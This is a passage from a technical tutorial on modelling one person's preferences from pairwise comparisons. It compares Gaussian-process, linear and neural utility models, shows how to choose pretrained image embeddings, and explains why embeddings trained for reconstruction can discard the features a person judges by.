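The basic model has a single peak and treats every number in the embedding as equally important. Giving each number its own importance raises the count of unknowns from d + 1 to 2d. If the numbers can also interact, the squared distance becomes (z − p)ᵀM(z − p), where M is a symmetric matrix. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, count d(d + 1)/2 + d unknowns in this version. That is 20 for an embedding of five numbers and 1,325 for one of fifty.

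Wang and colleagues also show that nothing can generally be learned about M from d or fewer comparisons by one person, even if the person states the exact size of every gap, because for any M some choice of p fits the data. Estimating the full matrix for one person is therefore realistic only when the embedding is very short. Pooling answers from many people can help, but only under further conditions.

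### Gaussian-process utility, step by step

With a Gaussian process, the utility function can be curved and have more than one peak. Chu and Ghahramani estimate the utility of each of the n distinct outputs the person has seen, then use similarity between embeddings to predict the utility of new outputs.

They start with a Gaussian-process prior with mean zero, in which the covariance between the utilities of two outputs depends on how far apart their embeddings are:

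k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly the utility can change. Utilities at outputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. Using z · z′ as the covariance instead gives the linear utility with a standard normal prior on each weight, so the example above is also a Gaussian process.

The probit model gives the probability of each answer, with σ as the standard deviation of the noise. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the answers.

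Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. If the person had given scores with normal noise, the posterior would also be normal, and simple algebra would give its mean and spread. A comparison instead multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve, which suppresses one side of it and leaves a lopsided distribution. In general, the integrals for that distribution's mean and spread have no simple solution. The probit model has the exact formula mentioned earlier, but using it requires computing a normal probability with one dimension per answer, so *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) draws samples in practice.

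Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation. They find the list of utilities û that minimizes

S(u) = −Σ log Φ((u_winner − u_loser)/(√2 σ)) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u,

where K is the n-by-n matrix of prior covariances. The sum is the total preference loss, and the other term penalizes large utilities and sharp changes between similar outputs. The function is convex, so a standard optimiser won't get stuck in a false minimum. If Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the preference loss at û, the approximate posterior is normal with mean û and covariance (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. In the one-weight example, the same formula applied to w has K = 1 and Λ = 0.24, which gives the variance of 0.81.

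For a new output, let k* be the list of its prior covariances with the n outputs already seen. Its predicted utility has

mean k*ᵀK⁻¹û and variance 1 − k*ᵀΛ(I + KΛ)⁻¹k*.

Far from every output the person has seen, k* is close to zero, so the predicted mean is close to zero and the variance is close to 1. A query rule can use this high variance to find outputs the model has little information about when choosing the next pair. To predict an answer, we subtract the second output's predicted mean from the first's and divide by √(2σ² + v), where v is the variance of the predicted difference. Applying Φ to the result gives the probability that the person prefers the first output, and greater uncertainty moves this probability towards 50%.

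### Setting the length-scale and the noise

The remaining unknowns are ℓ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that maximize the evidence, which is the probability of all the observed answers averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives

evidence ≈ exp(−S(û)) / √det(I + KΛ).

A very short length-scale makes almost any set of answers possible, so it gives little probability to the set we observed. A very long one may fit the answers only by assuming a lot of noise. Maximising the evidence balances these two problems without a separate test set. Chu and Ghahramani suggest starting the optimisation from several points, because it can settle on a poor solution.

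The model can also use a separate length-scale for each number in the embedding, which lets it ignore numbers that don't affect the utility. The benefit depends on how much data there is. On a housing dataset with 13 features and 700 training pairs, separate length-scales cut the share of misordered test pairs from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical dataset with 27 features and only 100 pairs, they raised it from 14.4% to 16.6%, although the results varied by about two points between trials. Across all five datasets, the single length-scale version misordered 12% to 18% of test pairs. The preferences in these tests were all computed from numerical targets, so the results don't show how well the method handles human inconsistency.

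With few answers, many values of ℓ and σ may fit about equally well, and choosing a single pair makes the predictions overconfident. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data Via Multi-Modal Surrogate* (2026) instead samples the utilities, length-scales and noise together, so its predictions average over the plausible values. This is slower but seems worthwhile with only a few dozen answers.

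### When the Laplace approximation fails

The approximation was accurate in the one-weight example because the prior was narrow compared with the noise. If w has a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, a single answer nearly rules out negative values but gives little information about how large w is. The exact posterior then has a mean of 7.9 and a variance of 38, but the Laplace approximation gives 3.4 and 24. The approximation is centered at the posterior's peak, which is near the steep side of the distribution, so it misses most of the long tail.

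Benavoli and colleagues found the same kind of error when they fitted a curve to seven error-free comparisons. The Laplace approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the spread at one point they examined. They then ran searches of 100 comparisons on six test functions with up to six inputs, repeating each search 20 times. The exact posterior gave better results than the approximation with every query rule they tried, and their sampling method took less computing time.

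The Laplace approximation is still common. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) both use it. It is a reasonable default when answers are noisy, but sampling is safer when the person is very consistent and the session is short.

### How much data a Gaussian process needs

A Gaussian process needs enough answers to cover the space at the resolution of its length-scale. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a person, Alice, whose utility for room temperature has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. The temperatures range from 10 to 25 degrees, a span ten times the length-scale of 1.5 degrees. After 19 error-free comparisons, the fitted model left it unclear whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it put the probability that she did close to 1, although the data didn't include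 that pair. An ideal-point utility could not represent her three peaks with any amount of data.

The number of answers needed can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions in the embedding. If the utility varies over four length-scales in every dimension, there are 4 regions to learn about in one dimension, 64 in three and 1,024 in five. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning more than three parameters from passengers' preferences took an impractical number of experiments in its setting. But a utility that changes slowly, or depends on only a few of the dimensions, needs far fewer answers than this suggests. That is presumably why Chu and Ghahramani could order most pairs in the chemical dataset from 100 comparisons.

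With the covariance above, the model also assumes that the utility is smooth, so it will blur a sudden drop, such as when a robot arm starts to hit the table. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which splits the space into regions and gives each region a constant utility with its own uncertainty. In tests on eight functions, it was competitive with Gaussian processes, particularly on the rugged functions. A person can also read the tree to see what the model has learned.

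### Neural-network utility

A small neural network has the form

u(z) = v · max(0, Wz + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b and v are lists of weights, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the preference loss. With enough entries (hidden units), such a network can approximate any continuous utility on a bounded region, including one with several peaks and interactions.

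A small network with five inputs and 64 hidden units has 448 weights, many more than a linear utility, and networks that take images directly have far more. A network may still need fewer than ten answers per weight, because penalising large weights and stopping training early both favour simpler functions, but no simple formula gives the number required. Christiano and colleagues' 700 comparisons per simulated robot task are a useful reference point, though they trained on video clips or trajectories rather than on a short embedding.

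An ordinary network outputs a utility estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several networks from different starting weights and use the spread of their estimates as that measure. The spread is only a rough guide, since all the networks can make the same error in a region with no data.

Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a Gaussian process is equivalent to a one-layer neural network with infinitely many hidden units. They prefer the Gaussian process for small datasets partly because it has few settings to tune. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outputs, so it is practical for a few hundred outputs, but networks or faster approximations are better suited to many thousands.

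### Choosing a form

The following rule of thumb assumes that one person answers every question and that the embedding contains what they care about.

| Answers | Up to about 5 numbers in z | 10 or more numbers in z |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Gaussian process with one length-scale | Linear with a prior, preferably after shortening z |
| 50 to 500 | Gaussian process, perhaps with separate length-scales | Linear or ideal-point, with about 10 answers per number |
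| Several thousand | Gaussian process or neural network | Several neural networks |

The choice between a linear and an ideal-point utility depends on whether the person is likely to want as much as possible of each feature or a moderate amount. If nobody knows, the ideal-point form is a reasonable choice because it has only one more unknown. With a long embedding and a few hundred answers, a Gaussian process with one length-scale is also worth fitting, since the same software can fit the linear utility by changing the covariance. Preference loss on new answers can again be used to choose between the Gaussian process and the linear utility.

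## Choosing a ready-made embedding

All four forms of utility require an embedding chosen in advance. The easiest option is an existing embedding, because it requires no answers from the person. It might consist of measurements of the output, features from a network trained for another task, or item descriptions from a company's recommender system.

### What each kind of embedding keeps

Measured attributes are numbers someone chose to calculate, such as the tilt of a cup, the drag on a wing or the average brightness of a painting. There are usually only a few, and their fitted weights are easy to interpret, but they capture only what their designer thought to measure. They are often the natural choice for simulator results, because most pretrained vision networks learned from photographs, and a flow field doesn't look like one.

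An image classifier is a neural network that predicts what a picture shows. The widely used classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. To get an embedding, we feed in an image and record the network's activity just before the layer that predicts the class. This gives 4,096 numbers for VGG-19 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Training rewards the network for separating classes, so it does little to make the network record differences within a class, such as whether a cup is upright or tilted.

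Self-supervised networks, such as Meta's DINOv2, learn from images without labels or captions. Roughly speaking, they are trained to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. This favours information that cropping and recolouring leave intact, which could be a problem if the person judges by framing or colour.

Image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, learn from captioned images. One encoder embeds images and another embeds text, and training brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. The image embeddings therefore tend to capture what people describe in captions, including style and mood as well as objects.

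A recommender system learns from what customers click on, buy or rate. A common method gives every customer and every item a short list of numbers, then adjusts the lists until together they predict the customers' behaviour. Items that appeal to the same people get similar lists, even if they look different. Of these embeddings, only the recommender's is learned directly from people's choices. But no customer has yet clicked on, bought or rated a newly generated image, so this method suits an existing catalogue better than a search for new outputs.

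Most of these embeddings, unlike an autoencoder's, come without a decoder, so a promising embedding can't be turned directly into an output. Search is still possible by trying an input x, running the generator and embedding the result.

### Which features survive

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested whether a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers can order images correctly, as a linear utility must. They fitted the weights to labelled images and measured the rank correlation between the true and predicted orders of other images. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

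| Attribute | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | CLIP (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic rating (AVA photographs) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Quality rating (KonIQ-10k photographs) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Head pitch (nodding) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Head yaw (turning left or right) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.12–0.44 |
| Head roll (tilting towards a shoulder) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.02–0.09 |

We can convert these correlations into approximate pairwise accuracy. If the predicted and true values have a joint normal distribution with ordinary correlation r, they order a random pair the same way with probability

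1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An r of 0.35 corresponds to ordering 61% of pairs correctly, and an r of 0.65 corresponds to 73%. After a small adjustment for rank correlations, CLIP would order about 75–78% of pairs of AVA photographs correctly, compared with 70% for DINOv2.

CLIP looks like the best choice for aesthetic ratings, but it would be a poor choice for the person who judges cups by their tilt, if the results for heads carry over to cups. It orders images of heads by roll barely better than chance, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.09. A more flexible utility wouldn't help much. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the correlation for roll only from 0.22 to 0.33, averaged over the study's seven networks. Retraining the whole network on the images raised it to 0.86, so the embeddings had lost most of the information about roll that the images contained.

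CLIP orders pitch very well but yaw and roll less well, even though captions seldom mention any of the three. One possible reason is that a mirror image reverses yaw and roll but not pitch, and the same caption usually fits both an image and its reflection. Whatever the cause, it is hard to predict from an embedding's training task alone which features it keeps.

Even when an embedding contains the right information, using it can take far more answers than one person will give. For the AVA ratings, the CLIP weights needed about 8,000 to 16,000 labelled photographs to come close to the result from all 230,000. Sonthalia and colleagues found that subtracting the embedding of one extreme example from that of another often gives a useful direction. Asking the person for a favourite and a least favourite output might therefore be an easy way to start.

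### Average taste and personal taste

Ratings like AVA's are averages over many people. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara et al., 2026) collected individual ratings of artworks, fashion photographs and landscapes from 129 people. The type of training mattered much more than the architecture for predicting each image's average rating. Starting from a CLIP network instead of an ordinary classifier raised the rank correlation from 0.62 to 0.70 for ResNet-50, and from 0.60 to 0.71 for a more recent architecture.

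But the raters' shared judgments of the images explained only 19% to 24% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from personal taste, differences in how raters used the scale, and noise. An embedding can therefore predict average ratings well and still miss much of what distinguishes one person's taste.

The choice of network layer can also matter. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) predicted individual ratings from 100 examples per person. Some attributes, including lighting and repetition, were clearer in the middle layers of the image encoders than in the last one. Reducing the final features to 11 directions associated with aesthetic attributes made the predictions worse on one of the two datasets, so a short list of sensible attributes can leave out too much even with only 100 ratings per person.

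### Learning one person's taste in clothes

*Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* (Dew, 2025) presents a survey method from marketing research for learning a new customer's taste in clothing from a short series of questions, without hand-labeling the clothes. The method gives each item an embedding of ten numbers and fits a separate Gaussian-process utility for each respondent.

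Dew obtained one set of embeddings by passing each product photograph through VGG-19, taking the 4,096 numbers before the classification layer, and reducing them to ten with PCA. The other set came from the company's own recommender system.

In the surveys with plain choices, Dew coded each answer as +0.5 or −0.5 and treated it as a score with normal noise. This is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry or probit model, but it gives exact formulas, so the program can update the utility estimate while the respondent waits. Dew either used informative priors for the length-scale and the noise or took their values from an earlier group of respondents.

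The online appendix reports a parallel set of studies in which people rated single items from 0 to 10. Each person rated 40 items, most of which the program chose according to its uncertainty. They then rated ten random items they hadn't seen and five that the model predicted they would like. All these studies used the recommender embeddings.

The main version of the method achieved an average correlation of 0.35 between predicted and actual ratings on the random items. A simpler method, which asked about random items and copied the rating of the nearest one, reached 0.17. If the normal approximation holds, the two methods would order about 61% and 56% of pairs correctly. They chose questions and made predictions differently, so we can't tell which difference helped more.

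The recommendations did better, with respondents rating about 80% of the recommended items above their own average from the training phase. That is encouraging for a search, but an implementation error left this task without a baseline, so we don't know how often random recommendations would have succeeded.

Dew also tried graded comparisons. The method predicted the preferred item in 74% of random pairs, compared with 62% for the nearest-item method. Both figures are probably too high, because Dew counted either prediction as correct when the person was indifferent.

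To compare embeddings, Dew refitted the utility to answers from an earlier survey with plain choices, changing only the numbers that described each item. The recommender embeddings predicted best throughout, and the VGG-19 embeddings with ten and twenty numbers did about equally well. Accuracy was only about 50% to 60%, so even the best embedding left most of the uncertainty after 40 answers. The comparison also favoured the recommender embeddings, because the program had used them to choose the questions. A live survey based on VGG-19 could have asked questions better suited to it.

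### PCA after the classifier

PCA compresses a classifier's features by keeping the directions in which they vary most, so it can discard the features a person cares about. If the photographs differ mainly in the fashion model's pose, pose may take up several of the ten numbers, while a small difference in neckline is lost.

Dew's results show that this can happen even when the original embedding comes from customers' behaviour. Reducing the recommender's ten numbers to five with PCA made the predictions worse, more so than with UMAP, a method designed mainly for drawing maps of data. The equal results for ten and twenty VGG-19 numbers are harder to interpret. The extra ten may have contained nothing useful, or 40 answers may have been too few to find out what they contained.

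A gentler alternative is to keep all 4,096 numbers and fit a linear utility with a normal prior on the weights. Suppose first that the person gives n scores with normal noise. For a principal direction with variance λ, the fitted weight is on average

nλ / (nλ + c)

times the true weight, where c is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a weight. With 40 scores and c = 10, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 29%. PCA would remove the second direction completely if it fell below the cut-off. Comparisons behave in a similar way, and the calculation stays fast because it can work with a matrix whose size depends on the number of outputs the person has seen.

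The prior still favours directions with high variance, though variance is often a poor guide to which features matter. We could rescale every direction to have the same variance, but then thousands of irrelevant directions would be as plausible as the right one, and 40 answers wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

### Ratings and comparisons of paintings

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50 features with 11 measured attributes, covering colour, edges, symmetry and similar properties, on 477 paintings, about half of them abstract. Five people had rated every painting from 0 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked it.

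A neural network using ResNet-50 features predicted the average of the five ratings with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 with the true values, compared with 0.30 to 0.58 for a linear model using the measured attributes. The correlation improved most for the beauty of abstract paintings, from 0.30 to 0.65. For liking abstract paintings, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. The two models differed in both type and features, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the features.

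Bethi and colleagues also trained the network on pairs. They made these pairs from the existing ratings, counting the higher-rated painting as the winner and skipping ties. The network gave each painting a utility, and training penalised any pair in which the winner's utility did not exceed the loser's by at least 1. The table gives the average correlation when they trained and tested a separate model for each person, using about 140 paintings for training.

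| Judgement | 11 attributes, ratings | ResNet-50, ratings | ResNet-50, up to 140 pairs | ResNet-50, up to 1,400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Beauty, representational | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Liking, representational | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The study reports correlations rather than pairwise accuracy. By the formula above, the models trained on up to 140 pairs would order roughly 56–59% of new pairs correctly, and ten times as many pairs would raise this only to about 58–60%. The extra pairs reused the same 140 or so ratings, so they contained much less new information than 1,400 new answers would. They also couldn't contain cycles, as real comparisons can.

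Noise in the ratings explains part of the poor result, but probably not all of it. When Hayashi and colleagues showed people the same images twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.58. A perfect model of each person's stable taste would then correlate at about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with a single rating. The images and raters were different, so this is only a rough guide, but 0.40 is well below it. The embedding may have lost features that these people cared about, or 140 paintings may have been too few to learn the weights, and the study can't separate these explanations.

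Bethi and colleagues collected some real comparisons in a small survey that timed people's answers. Five people took an average of 11 seconds for each comparison and 27 seconds for each rating. The researchers didn't train a model on those comparisons, so the survey doesn't show how well real answers work with ResNet-50 features.

### Looking alike and being liked

Much of the evidence for ready-made embeddings concerns similarity rather than preference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly by showing people a small image patch with two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. Distances between the features of trained networks, both classifiers and self-supervised networks, predicted the answers much better than older measures did. Untrained networks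 did much worse than trained ones.

Those judgements were about blur, noise and other distortions of the same patch. Networks do less well when people compare different objects. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people which of three images was the odd one out. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the images came from broadly different categories, the networks matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, and DINOv2 did best. People agreed with each other 62% of the time. When two of the images shared a category and the third didn't, most networks scored between 82% and 94%, close to the 89% for people. Further training on simulated human judgements raised the networks' scores on broadly different categories to 66–69%.

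More recent results are not reassuring either. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed people two pairs of images and asked which pair was more alike. Versions of CLIP and SigLIP agreed with the majority on about 59% to 64% of the 100 image questions, a sample so small that each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, across a set of questions that included words as well as images. Similarity also depends on the network. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the correlation between two networks' similarity patterns was typically 0.2 to 0.5 before any fitting to human answers.

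None of this directly shows whether an embedding can predict preferences. A person may love a dress in red and hate it in green, even though photographs of the two look very much alike, and may like two completely different dresses equally. As with text embeddings, similarity depends on every direction in the embedding space, while a linear utility depends on only one.

DINOv2 was the best of the original networks at matching people's judgements of broad similarity, but in the study by Sonthalia and colleagues it was the worst of seven at ordering photographs by aesthetic rating. The similarity and aesthetics studies used different images, so the contrast is only suggestive. However, *Projecting Beauty* (2026) cites several studies that successfully predicted aesthetic ratings from features of the DINO family.

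How closely an embedding's distances need to match what people find similar depends on the form of the utility. A linear utility can work well even if they don't match, provided some direction in the embedding tracks what people like. Ideal-point utilities and Gaussian processes with the usual covariance rely on distances, so those distances have to reflect changes in preference. If an embedding puts the red and green dresses close together, then for the person who loves the red one and hates the green one, the Gaussian process needs a short length-scale, which takes more answers to fit.

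When the outputs are generated images, image-text models have the advantage that they can measure how well each image matches its prompt. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) used pairs of images made from the same prompt and found that the preferred images matched their captions more closely, as measured by a mapping between image and text features. This is presumably because people like images that show what they asked for. The match is less useful for predicting preferences when every candidate follows the prompt and the choice is a matter of taste. Image reward models are trained on many people's choices to capture more of that taste.

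### Making the choice

For an existing catalogue with plenty of customer data, the recommender's embedding is the first one to try. For photographs and generated images, an image-text model is a sensible default. We can add measured attributes for geometric properties that might matter, such as an angle or a position. Each extra attribute adds only one weight to a linear utility. In a Gaussian process, the attribute needs either a scale large enough to affect distances or its own length-scale.

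We can partly check an embedding before asking the person any questions. If the generator can produce the same cup at several tilts and brightness levels, we can measure how far the embedding moves as each one changes. If it barely moves when the tilt changes, the person's answers about tilt will be hard to use.

The answers don't depend on the embedding, so we can reuse the same comparisons to test several candidates. After 50 to 100 answers, we can fit the same form of utility to each embedding, leaving out a few answers at a time, and compare the preference loss on the answers left out. With so few answers, only large differences are informative. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error from 100 test answers is about five percentage points. If two embeddings are that close, the shorter one is usually better, because we will have fewer weights to estimate from later answers.

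## Checking what a reconstruction-trained embedding has discarded

When no ready-made embedding suits the outputs, as often happens with simulator results, we can train one on the outputs using PCA or an autoencoder. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared difference between the outputs and their decoded copies. It gives no special weight to the features the person judges by.

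### Why squared error favours whatever varies most

With an embedding of one number, PCA keeps only one pattern of variation. By Pythagoras' theorem, the average squared error that remains is

total variance − variance along the pattern,

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the output. The total doesn't depend on the pattern, so the smallest error comes from the pattern with the most variance. An embedding of K numbers keeps the K patterns with the most variance, for the same reason.

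In an image, a feature's variance depends on both how many pixels it changes and how much it changes each one. Suppose the images of the cup have 4,096 pixels. The background's brightness changes all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.047 per pixel, which gives a total variance of about 9. The tilt changes only 100 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, which gives a total variance of 1. Brightness therefore has about nine times the variance of tilt, even though tilt changes each affected pixel about twice as much.

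A nonlinear autoencoder can follow curved patterns, so it can often keep more information in the same number of dimensions. Large features still account for most of the error that training can remove.

Units also matter when an output mixes different quantities. Recording pressure in pascals instead of kilopascals multiplies its variance by a million. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but it doesn't help with the cup, where every pixel already has the same unit.

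A low overall error can also hide a large error in one variable. *BG4Sea* (2026) compresses 31 variables describing ocean chemistry, biology and physics into 32 numbers. PCA with 32 components explains 87.5% of the variance in the anomalies, which are departures from typical conditions. An autoencoder of the same size reproduced most anomalies well but did worse on iron and silica. Errors in the raw values didn't reveal this, presumably because typical conditions account for most of the raw variation.

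### The cup in numbers

Suppose brightness and tilt vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, and their patterns are at right angles. One-dimensional PCA keeps brightness because that leaves an error of 1, while keeping tilt would leave an error of 9. The resulting embedding explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance, but it predicts the preferences of a person who judges only by tilt with 50% accuracy, which is chance level.

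The formula used earlier to convert correlations into pairwise accuracy also covers people who care a little about brightness. Let r be the correlation between the embedding and the utility, and assume that the two have a joint normal distribution. For two random outputs, we can rescale the difference in embedding to e₁ and the difference in utility to r e₁ + √(1 − r²) e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables. The point (e₁, e₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs in a fraction arccos(r)/π of those directions, so

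accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the person judges only by tilt, r is 0 and accuracy is 50%. If a unit of tilt matters ten times as much to them as a unit of brightness, r is 0.29 and accuracy is 59%. If it matters three times as much, accuracy is 75%, and if both matter equally, it is 90%. The embedding explains 90% of the variance in every case. These figures measure accuracy against the person's true utility, so noise in the answers would lower them.

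For an embedding with several numbers, r is the correlation between the utility and the best weighted sum of those numbers.

A correlation between features can hide the problem until the search begins, as with the tilted cups that also had larger handles. If brightness and tilt had a correlation of 0.5, the one-number PCA embedding would order 68% of random pairs correctly for the person who judges only by tilt, but a search would still mostly change the background.

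### Why more answers can't repair the loss

A utility model that receives only the embedding z is a function û(z), so it must give two outputs with the same z the same utility. The response model must then give each a 50% chance of being chosen, even if the person has compared them a hundred times and always picked the same one. Replacing a linear utility with a Gaussian process or a neural network doesn't help, because these are also functions of z.

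More answers improve the estimate of û, so accuracy approaches the best that the embedding allows. For the person who judges only by tilt, that limit is 50%. The model's uncertainty also shrinks as answers accumulate, which can be misleading. A Gaussian process may correctly infer, with very little uncertainty, that this person's utility is flat in brightness, while its predictions remain useless.

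Losing the feature also limits the search. If the program creates candidates by choosing values of z and decoding them, every candidate has the average tilt. The person will therefore find them all about equally good, and no choice of z can produce the cup they want.

### When reconstruction agrees with the task

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, work out when an embedding trained for reconstruction is also the best one for predicting labels. They use a linear encoder whose embedding feeds both a linear decoder and a linear predictor, and minimise

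prediction error + λ × reconstruction error.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows, the solution approaches PCA. The best encoder that outputs K numbers is the same for every λ only if the K main patterns of similarity among the images match those among their labels. In matrix terms, if X has one image per column and Y has one label per column, the top K eigenvectors of XᵀX and YᵀY must span the same space.

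In the cup example, K = 1 and the label is the utility. The main pattern among the images is the list of their brightness values, and among the labels it is the list of their tilts. The condition fails because it requires one list to be a multiple of the other, and brightness and tilt are unrelated.

Balestriero and LeCun report that real datasets never met the condition exactly, so they also measured partial agreement on seven of them. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification agreed closely even when the embedding had 20% as many numbers as the image. Agreement was lower with more classes, and lower still for TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. There, agreement rose only in proportion to how many numbers the embedding had, and was complete only when the embedding had as many as the image.

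They then trained a small neural network to classify TinyImageNet photographs with part of their pixel variation removed. With only the highest-variance directions, which contained 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% accuracy. With only the lowest-variance directions, which contained 20%, it reached 55%.

The two sets of directions overlap slightly, as the percentages show. The low-variance set should contain far more directions, because a few large patterns account for most of the variance in photographs. The test therefore shows that the high-variance directions leave out a lot of useful information, but not that a typical low-variance direction is more informative than a typical high-variance one. 45% accuracy is also far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so "uninformative" in the paper's title seems too strong.

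The order in which autoencoders learn makes the problem worse. Balestriero and LeCun found that training captured low-variance directions exponentially more slowly than high-variance ones. Decoded images can look good long before the embedding contains the details needed for classification, so their appearance is a poor guide to when to stop training. Longer training helps only if the embedding has room for those details.

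You can't tell from reconstruction error whether an embedding has kept the features that preferences depend on. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes, adding a classification term to the loss for one of each pair. The extra term left reconstruction error essentially unchanged on training and test images, but classification accuracy at the same error ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Adding a preference term to the loss might likewise help the embedding keep those features without making the decoded images worse, if the embedding has enough dimensions.

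All these experiments concern classification rather than preference. How much a person likes a photograph may depend on its overall brightness, which rarely affects the class of the object in it. For someone who judges pictures of rooms by how light they are, the high-variance directions could be the right ones to keep.

### Masking, noise and other ways to train

Many autoencoders learn to restore a damaged input rather than copy an intact one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise does not change which features a linear autoencoder selects. With noise of variance s, training ranks a direction of variance v by v²/(v + s), which always increases with v, so the high-variance directions still come first.

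Masking, which hides parts of the image, can change the ranking. It improved agreement with classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but most forms of masking reduced agreement on images of Arabic digits, where it was already good. The best patch size also varied between datasets.

*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) explains why masking can help. An ordinary autoencoder can reduce its error by keeping any large variation, even random noise in one pixel. When the task is to predict hidden pixels from visible ones, only variation that several pixels share is useful. A one-number embedding trained with masking would probably still discard the tilt, though, because thousands of pixels share the brightness of the background.

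*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares reconstruction with DINOv2's approach of matching altered copies of an image, using a linear model where some features matter and the rest are noise. Both methods can learn to ignore the noise if the alterations resemble it closely enough. As the variance of the noise grows, reconstruction needs ever stronger alterations, while the strength needed for matching levels off. Reconstruction is therefore better when the noise varies little and worse when it varies a lot.

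Their model also shows that more unlabelled data can't make up for poorly chosen alterations. With another ten thousand simulated cups, the embedding would still encode brightness instead of tilt.

Tests on photographs were consistent with the theory. When Van Assel and colleagues increased corruptions such as blur and pixelation from the mildest level to the most severe, the classification accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by an average of 25%. Accuracy fell by 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL, two networks trained on altered copies.

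But someone has to choose alterations that match what the person ignores, and we usually collect comparisons because we don't know what the person ignores. Random rotations, for example, would remove the tilt.

The variance argument also does not always hold for nonlinear autoencoders. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses artificial data on which a linear autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error on test data but classifies no better than chance. Nonlinear autoencoders have higher reconstruction errors but classify much better. A nonlinear autoencoder is therefore worth testing even when PCA fails.

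With enough data and a long embedding, reconstruction can work well. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a masked autoencoder called Pixio on 2 billion web images, hiding larger blocks of each image and using a deeper decoder than usual. Distances in indoor scenes estimated from Pixio's features, without further training of the encoder, had a typical error of 0.27 metres, compared with 0.32 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Pixio also averaged 78.4 on four sets of robot tasks, compared with 75.3 for DINOv3. It did worse than DINOv3 when a linear classifier was used to identify the objects in photographs.

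A masked autoencoder such as Pixio is worth trying if the person might judge by angles or positions, because Pixio is strong on geometry and CLIP did badly on tilted heads. But Pixio has more than a thousand features per image, and reducing them to five with PCA would bring back the original problem.

### Small objects that vanish from robots' images

Some of the clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Dreamer, a program that does this from camera images, compresses the images into an embedding, learns to predict how the embedding will change, and trains the controller on those predictions.

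Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found in *Dreaming* that small objects often disappeared from Dreamer's reconstructions, even when the task depended on them. They replaced the decoder with a contrastive loss, which trains the embedding to tell different images apart. The table gives average scores for some of their 15 tasks.

| Task | Dreamer, with reconstruction | Dreaming, without it |
|---|---|---|
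| Reach a small target | 8 | 868 |
| Turn an object to a small target | 264 | 752 |
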